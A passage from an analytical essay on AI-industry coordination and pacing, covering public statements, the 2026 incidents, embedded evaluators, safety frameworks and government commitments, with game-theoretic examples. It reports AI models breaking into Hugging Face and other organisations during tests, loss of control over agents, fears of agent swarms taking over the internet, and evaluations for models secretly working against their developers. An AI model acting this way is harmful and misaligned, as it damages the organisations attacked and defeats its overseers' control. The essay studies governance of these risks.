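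Nuclear operators also needed the government's permission to operate. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that oil companies do too, which is one reason the commission thought they could copy INPO. American AI developers need no licence to train a model, so an INPO for AI would have no comparable regulator behind it. Insurance could supply some of the missing pressure. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes a law requiring leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer they jointly own. He doubts that this will happen unless the government requires it.

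The speed of AI development is another difficulty. INPO inspected each plant every two years, and the reactor changed little between visits. An AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. If inspectors took three years to deal with a case like Peach Bottom at an AI company, the model that worried them would be obsolete by then, and the company might have repeated the same mistakes with a much more powerful one.

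AI also has no agreed measure comparable to a factory's chemical emissions or a reactor's yearly count of emergency shutdowns. Without one, an AI developer could satisfy a code through minor changes, much as a chemical company could by saving paper. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and the chemical industry was one of the most closely measured in the country. If all the frontier developers joined the same programme at once, there would also be no outsiders to compare them with. The simplest remedy is to start collecting the same incident data from every developer before a programme begins, so that there is at least a baseline for comparison.

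## Have public statements of concern changed what AI developers expect of one another?

AI developers have no equivalent of INPO, but many of their leaders have signed public statements of concern since 2017. Such a statement can slow a race if it leads a developer to expect more restraint from its rivals and to act on that expectation. Since outsiders can't see what a developer expects, they can compare what it did before and after each statement and ask whether something else, such as an accident, explains any difference.

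### Signing and carrying on

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, brought AI researchers and company leaders together at Asilomar in California. They agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. The one on race avoidance read: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who then co-chaired OpenAI, signed the principles.

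Nobody defined corner-cutting or settled what a signatory should do if a rival cut corners. In 2018 OpenAI made a similar pledge, to assist a safety-conscious rival. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google announced a competitor within ten weeks, and the kind of race the signatories had hoped to avoid was under way. The principles may have made some people more careful, but it is hard to point to a decision that any company made differently because of them.

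In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who led OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it along with hundreds of researchers. This came close to an ideal test of shared concern, because the statement was blunt and each of the three could see that the other two had signed the same words.

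Their companies carried on much as before. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November and Google released Gemini in December. The companies also made safety promises to the White House that summer, but none promised to slow development.

One explanation is that the signatories didn't mean it. Amodei gave another in September 2026, writing that slowing AI in 2023 would have "made little sense". The models of the time couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone very well, so he thought studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he believed this in 2023, he could have sincerely signed the statement without wanting anyone, including himself, to pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is the region of low danger, where both firms prefer to race and a joint statement can't slow them down. The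 statement made it common knowledge that the three men were worried about AI, but not that each would hold back if the others did.

Two other public appeals asked for more. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, about two weeks after he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI. A newcomer gains more than anyone from a pause by the leaders, so they could infer little from his signature about what he would do. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a call for a moratorium on superintelligence, which gathered over 50,000 signatures according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The heads of the leading companies did not sign, which was more informative than the 50,000 signatures for a developer predicting its rivals' behaviour.

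### The incidents of 2026

From July 2026 the companies had more specific reasons for concern. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. Meta and Google later made similar admissions about their models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

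Some companies came forward more freely than others. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 of its own test runs. OpenAI had less choice, because Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and made it public. Meta blamed a misconfiguration during a test by an outside security firm, and it is unclear whether anyone had pressed it to disclose this. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

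Rivals still can't be sure that they have heard everything. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI may be able to answer the allegation.

Unlike a statement of concern, these admissions were evidence about the risk itself. They also concerned the risk from a developer's own haste, which is the kind most likely to make it slow down. Amodei warned against dismissing the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, and argued that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

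The same news could have made the companies trust each other less, since each learned that its rivals' precautions had failed. It also makes any restraint after July hard to interpret, because the incidents might have led the companies to show it even if nobody had signed anything.

### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later reached 1,386. Senior figures also signed, including Amodei and two of Anthropic's other co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also names Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed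 the letter by 29 July.

The signatories asked for less than some of the headlines implied. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", as quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools the signatories wanted the US government to help build as a way to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The letter doesn't define when slowing down would be necessary, and no company committed to doing anything if that point came.

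The letter made it public that senior people at rival companies shared a worry about the pace of development. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) points out that the signatories also acknowledged no company was in a position to slow down alone. A rival who read the letter carefully would have learned that the signatories wanted everyone to slow down, which is encouraging in an assurance game, but also that they expected their own companies to keep racing until then, which gives the rival a reason to race too.

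Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of what employees think independently of their bosses, but better evidence of what OpenAI was willing to be associated with, which matters more to a rival company.

The companies did not agree about open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Releasing these models affects how easily developers could slow down, because they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Days before, several of the companies had backed a letter in favour of open weights. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic's name was missing from the letter, and that three days later the company published its own position, which stressed the risk of misuse.

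### Amodei's offer and the replies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps, only the first of which Anthropic committed to taking whatever anyone else did:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.
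3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had done so, but he did not propose that they stop training models. He thought that gaining even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

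Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk wrote "Dario is right" and added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Hassabis as another supporter.

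Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk's version might even make restraint harder. If companies keep building at full speed but release later, each will know less about how far ahead the others are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have more to gain by cheating when they can't see each other's unreleased systems.

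Other company heads were unconvinced. Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that the industry didn't need to slow down as a whole, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that calls like Amodei's protect the companies already in the lead.

Several commentators agreed with Gomez. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (The American Conservative) argued that heavy regulation would stifle new companies that couldn't afford to comply. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepted that a commercial race was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning it and was about to sell shares to the public.

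Even if Amodei is sincere, his rivals would have reason to discount what he said, because a leader that persuades everyone to slow down together keeps its lead. But this objection is weaker against the first step, which burdened Anthropic even if nobody copied it. It also doesn't explain why Altman agreed, since OpenAI was losing to Anthropic at the time, according to Karpf.

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold China back. The second and third steps therefore lacked the government support they depended on. Trump did accept outside evaluation, which was part of the voluntary White House Accord that he and six companies signed on 29 September.

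### Did Altman match a promise or a practice?

Altman's pledge is the clearest case of one developer responding publicly to another. He made it within hours of Amodei's statement and in almost the same terms, with no new accident in between. If Amodei had said nothing that Saturday, Altman would probably not have promised employee-like access that day.

But OpenAI was already moving in this direction. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, had each sent a researcher to work inside OpenAI, with access to its code, its documents and some of its staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that this pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August, so it ended a month before Amodei's essay. Altman also said that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks. The essay may have hastened a decision OpenAI was going to make anyway,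 and made it more ambitious.

Altman may also have matched the pledge without expecting Anthropic to show any more restraint. In his November essay, Amodei describes what he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that after a few do so, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. If this happened with evaluators, OpenAI's payoffs changed because having no evaluators would have made it less attractive to researchers, but its estimate of p need not have changed. Amodei gives no figures, and he has an obvious interest in believing that his company improves the others. But competition for staff is a plausible reason to copy a rival's safety practice, and it works even between companies that don't trust each other.

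### From employee-like access to a whitelist

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would send assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their work was more intrusive than a test of a finished model. Apollo would look for signs that models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers. METR would study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Transluce would spend six weeks on site checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

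The assessors could still see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These details come from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

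In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that their access did not meet Altman's commitment. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge. This matters for judging the essay's influence because by November OpenAI had two promises to keep, including one to the president.

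Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with such ties should do such evaluations. Anthropic also invited METR, which has no such partnership with it, to examine internal data and interview staff.

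Amodei had written that the evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people as saying that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, while it keeps the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

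In October OpenAI also dismissed three employees. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and disputed that it was discouraging contact with evaluators.

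An example with invented numbers shows why the terms of access matter to a rival. Suppose that Birch is 60% confident that Alder will hold back, and will hold back itself only if it is at least 2/3 confident. A narrow programme is easy to offer, so suppose that 90% of companies that mean to hold back would offer one, as would 70% of those that mean to race. Seeing one raises Birch's confidence to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.28), or about 66%, just below the 2/3 it needs. A programme that gave evaluators unrestricted access would be harder for a racing company to accept. If 70% of companies that mean to hold back and 20% of those that mean to race would offer it, Birch's confidence rises to 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.08), or 84%, which is enough for it to hold back.

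Even evaluators with full access can learn only so much from tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in WAMC's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative about a model outside the test setting. But finding out whether a company has started a large training run is easier than finding out whether a model is safe, and it may be enough to help slow a race.

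### Before and after

The table sets out the main changes in the developers' conduct from July to the end of November 2026.

| Date | What the developer did | What came before it | Evidence that a public statement made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 11 August | OpenAI let two outside researchers inspect its monitoring system | The Hugging Face attack | None: the work began before the employees' letter |
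| August | OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks | The attack, then the employees' letter | Weak |
| 12 September | Altman promised evaluators with employee-like access | Amodei's promise, the same day | Strong for the promise |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, and halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Amodei's essay, but also new incidents and the concerns of its own researchers | Weak |
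| 16 November | OpenAI announced four assessors with limited access | Altman's promise and the White House Accord | Moderate |
| 30 November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Amodei's September essay, and no particular incident | Moderate for Anthropic acting on its own words; none for a response to a rival |

OpenAI's pauses were the most expensive of these actions, but they may not have resulted from the new mood. The August pause came before Amodei's essay, and both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its own agents. A company in that position has reason to stop and repair its systems whatever its rivals are doing.

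WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei put off the first stage of training from November to January to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). He said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. He called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, the delay is nearly half of that gap.

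That could make the delay a costly signal if rivals believe that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November, which they can't easily check. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after its initial public offering. Other news may have moved the price, but a company that meant to race would also be happy to announce a delay if doing so raised its share price.

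No rival had publicly matched the delay by the end of November, though it was then only hours old. Amodei's call for a slower pace had been public for eleven weeks, and Google at least showed little sign of slowing down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and not a strong source, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Releases are an imperfect guide to pace, since Google would have trained some of those models before September.

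The only outside measurement of a developer's speed is not encouraging either. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. The comparison is with 2025, so it can't show whether Anthropic slowed after September. But a speedup that large can offset a six-week delay, since a company working twice as fast does in three weeks what used to take it six.

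### What developers believe about one another

Bursztyn and colleagues measured pluralistic ignorance in Riyadh by asking each man about his own view and what he thought his neighbours' views were. No well-known survey has asked the staff or executives of AI companies about both their own views and their rivals'. The letters show that many people at several companies are worried, but not whether their rivals had previously believed they weren't, or whether anyone's estimate of p has risen.

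Some employees evidently think it is a problem that AI companies don't know one another's positions. Staff at Google and OpenAI wrote an open letter opposing what they saw as government pressure on AI companies to accept military work without limits. They argued that officials were dividing the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. It can also become harder to speak frankly inside a company. Mikita Balesni, one of the three people OpenAI dismissed, said that his former colleagues were confused about what to believe and afraid to speak.

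The most direct evidence about executives' expectations comes from OpenAI. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, published an essay proposing that developers agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, which is the assurance problem.

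OpenAI's remedy was to publish more about itself. It said it would release figures for its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to 1/4 reduces the perplexity to 4, so lower is better. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that developers would use this measure, with others, to set thresholds. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could still reliably monitor its models' behaviour.

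If other developers did the same, each could see roughly how fast the others were moving. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need this information to hold one another to a slower pace. Without a shared understanding that they will slow down, the figures could do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when a small lead is decisive, rivals who learn they are nearly level may cut corners on safety.

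The figures are also hard to compare. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admitted this, and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's numbers because they come from its internal code. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common one, but he wants the law to set the limits, whereas OpenAI proposed an agreement among developers. Altman and Brockman did not say who would check that developers kept to the limits, or what would happen if they didn't.

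## Have published codes and commitments changed what AI developers do?

A company that publishes a code of conduct gives its rivals more useful information than one that only signs a statement of concern, because they learn how it intends to behave as well as that it is worried. Since 2023 governments have obtained four main sets of commitments from AI developers. At least twelve companies have also written frontier safety frameworks, which set out the model capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards.

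### What a written rule can add

Outsiders can check a company's conduct more easily against a precise, published rule than against a promise to show "appropriate caution", which doesn't specify what would count as a breach. Staff, customers and regulators may think worse of a company that ignores its own rule, and a rival that knows this has more reason to expect the company to follow it.

Suppose Alder and Birch are in the earlier prisoner's dilemma (a = 10, b = 0, c = 12, d = 4), and each publishes a rule against releasing any model that fails a certain test. A company that breaks the rule loses 5 in reputation if outsiders notice. If they would notice 60% of the time, the expected loss is 3. Racing alone is then worth 9 and mutual racing 1, so the companies are in an assurance game with a trust threshold of 1/2. But if the rule is so vague that outsiders would recognise only 20% of breaches,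 the expected loss is 1. Racing alone is then worth 11, and each company still does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care code was vague in this way, and its members cut pollution no faster than other companies. An AI code could fail for the same reason, or because a company values a lead over its competitors more than its reputation.

### Four sets of commitments

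| Commitments | Who signed | What they promised | What happens if they don't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House voluntary commitments** (July 2023) | Seven companies at first, and 16 by July 2024 | To test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, and report publicly on what models can and can't do | No penalty |
| **Frontier AI Safety Commitments** (Seoul, May 2024) | 16 companies at first, including some from Asia and the Middle East | To publish a safety framework by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their own thresholds | No penalty |
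| **EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI** (July 2025) | Most leading Western developers, but not Meta; xAI signed only the safety chapter | To keep a safety framework, assess and reduce severe risks, go ahead with a model only if they judge those risks acceptable, and report serious incidents | Signing is optional, but the AI Act behind the code allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
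| **White House Accord on Super Intelligence** (29 September 2026) | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | To set up internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a supervising committee of the board | No legal penalty |

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the first version of the 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any already on the market. A signatory could release a model about as capable as GPT-4 without doing any of the promised testing. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

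The Seoul commitments were the first of the four in which companies promised outright that, in an extreme case, they would not build an AI system. But the commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, so a company could avoid ever having to act on the promise by setting them high.

Signing the EU's code is voluntary, but a developer that declines must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. Like the Seoul commitments, the code's safety chapter includes a promise not to go ahead with a model that is too dangerous, and relies heavily on the company's own judgement of what is acceptable.

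The 2026 accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who should check a company's work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, an independent auditor or evaluator tests whether the company's controls work, and a board committee receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems. These terms don't set a level of capability at which a company must stop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed them up as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that others at the meeting, including Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, did not sign.

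### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic committed to pause if it was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and write that many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

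In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that two kinds of report it was introducing paralleled those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

The dates suggest that governments mattered too. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline and 17 months after Anthropic's. Copying a rival would not by itself explain why all three published in the same month.

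Williams and Freund write that the companies' frameworks later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Developers had previously faced no penalty for breaking the commitments in their frameworks. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and can impose a small penalty, up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow what they published.

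It also gives companies a reason to be careful about what they put in the document the law covers. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to match the Californian and European rules, and keeps it separate from its Preparedness Framework, which describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. There are innocent reasons for separating the documents, since the laws use their own definitions and reporting rules, but doing so may leave the most ambitious promises in the document that is hardest to enforce.

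Anthropic's example seems to explain what the frameworks look like, while government pressure better explains why so many companies have one. Both explanations could hold even if no company became more confident that its rivals would hold back. A company can copy a rival's policy because it is a convenient template, a minister has asked for one, or recruits expect one.

### What the compliance scores measure

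Wang and colleagues made the most detailed study of whether companies kept the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence on each in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

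The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to copy it. Eleven of them scored nothing and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right, because the other five companies scored at most two-thirds each.)

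Information sharing is the commitment that bears most directly on cooperation, and its scores depended heavily on what the researchers asked.

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that discloses information about risks | 7 of 16 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |

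Every company met the first indicator because they had all joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that members told one another about risks through the consortium. The two companies that shared information with the government, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed agreements giving the institute access to their models. Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier check by *MIT Technology Review*, which asked the seven original signatories what they had done in the first year. The six that replied had made progress on testing and on watermarking AI-generated content, but there was less evidence of progress on sharing information.

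A high score doesn't mean that a company behaves well. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies chose to publish, so a company that had excellent security but published nothing about it would score zero on security. They also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that undercut it. Some points required no effort. Many of the 14 companies with full marks for watermarking audio and images got them because they made no audio or image models. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway.

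The study also has no measurements from before the companies signed, so it can't show whether signing changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, this is the reverse of Responsible Care, which attracted companies that polluted more than others in their sector.

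A company can also keep most of its promises and still be unprepared, if the promises were modest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2025, which rated seven companies on their readiness for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic got a D and Google DeepMind a D−. OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek all failed. OpenAI's F covers almost the same period as its 83% from Wang and colleagues. The results differ because the index's reviewers graded companies against what they thought was necessary, while Wang and colleagues graded them against what the companies had agreed to.

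The simplest test of the Seoul commitments is whether each signatory published a framework. By Williams and Freund's count, 12 companies, including Anthropic, had one in early 2026. Even if all 12 had signed at the summit, at least four of the original 16 signatories still had none a year after the deadline. Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the commitments, and the promise not to build a model that is too dangerous would be much more expensive to keep.

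### Following a policy when it becomes expensive

The clearest sign that a framework can change its own author's behaviour comes from Anthropic. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which its policy required once it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Williams and Freund report that these protections took a great deal of work. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes pushing the company to meet goals as one of the policy's past successes.

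But those protections were largely in Anthropic's interest whatever its rivals did. Blocking requests about weapons spares a company a serious scandal and hurts it much less than letting competitors get ahead. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it kept these protections and dropped its promise to pause. It also turned its commitment to security strong enough to keep a hostile government from stealing its models into a recommendation for the whole industry. Responsible Care seems to have followed the same pattern, doing more about accidents than about pollution.

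OpenAI faced a harder test in August 2026. Its framework has two main levels of danger, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused the activities involving Astra that didn't meet its new, stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached Critical and described the safeguards it would need for release.

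Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on how strictly one reads it. It did not stop all work on Astra when it first suspected the danger. It could reply that the rule applies only once a model has reached Critical, and that by the time it judged Astra Critical, it had specified the safeguards. But OpenAI had left the Critical standard blank in 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from that time, noted that the company hadn't yet worked out how to respond at this level, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company that defines the standard when it already has a model it wants to release effectively decides how long its own halt will last.

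Still, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power it needs, and that the company now requires it for all reinforcement learning on its most capable models. If a rival could confirm that figure, it would be better evidence of caution than anything in the framework, because a company interested only in speed would not want to use that much extra computing power on monitoring.

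According to the same report, this monitoring wasn't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A company can therefore fail to protect itself without deciding to break a rule. A policy that links safeguards to capabilities works only if the company measures the capabilities correctly and early enough.

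Outsiders can struggle to learn even basic facts about how a company carries out its policy. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. A rival trying to judge how seriously OpenAI took its framework would have had to decide which account to believe.

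By November OpenAI was claiming that its requirements had slowed it down. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it wrote that it was pacing both development and release, and now wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But it introduced many of these requirements after the Hugging Face attack, not because the 2025 framework called for them. The framework gave OpenAI a vocabulary and a procedure for responding, but the accident seems to have done more to change its behaviour.

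### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of their restraint depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025. It covers a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only on three conditions:

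1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a reckless rival could raise the danger to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would do little to reduce it. OpenAI wrote that it added the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom. In its announcement of the new framework, it wrote that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements", and listed much the same conditions in the next sentence. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that centred on the quoted sentence. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

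The third condition is stronger than the critics' short quotation suggests. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger is that companies repeatedly cut their safety to slightly below their rivals'. OpenAI's clause rules that out. If a rival's safety level were 0.3 and OpenAI's were 0.8, OpenAI could drop to just above 0.3 but no lower. If every developer except one followed the same rule, those following it would all stay above the least careful company. But that company would still set the minimum for everyone, and it might not have a framework.

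The condition about overall risk is weaker, because several companies can each satisfy it and still increase the risk together. Suppose a reckless developer has created a 10% risk of disaster, and four others each relax their safeguards enough to add an independent 1% risk. Each of the four might call its own addition insignificant, but together they raise the total risk to about 13.5%.

### How Anthropic reversed its default

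Anthropic's promise to pause included an exception from the start, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added its own exception six months later, so the practice of including one may have spread from Anthropic along with the practice of writing a framework.

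Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, removed the language that had implied a pause. The policy now separates things Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing protections, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promises to try to stay in line with the recommendations "where we can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". Williams and Freund add that Anthropic would adopt stronger safeguards if it had a clear lead.

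Few companies have described an assurance game so plainly. The condition in the last quotation is a trust threshold, although Anthropic doesn't say how confident it needs to be.

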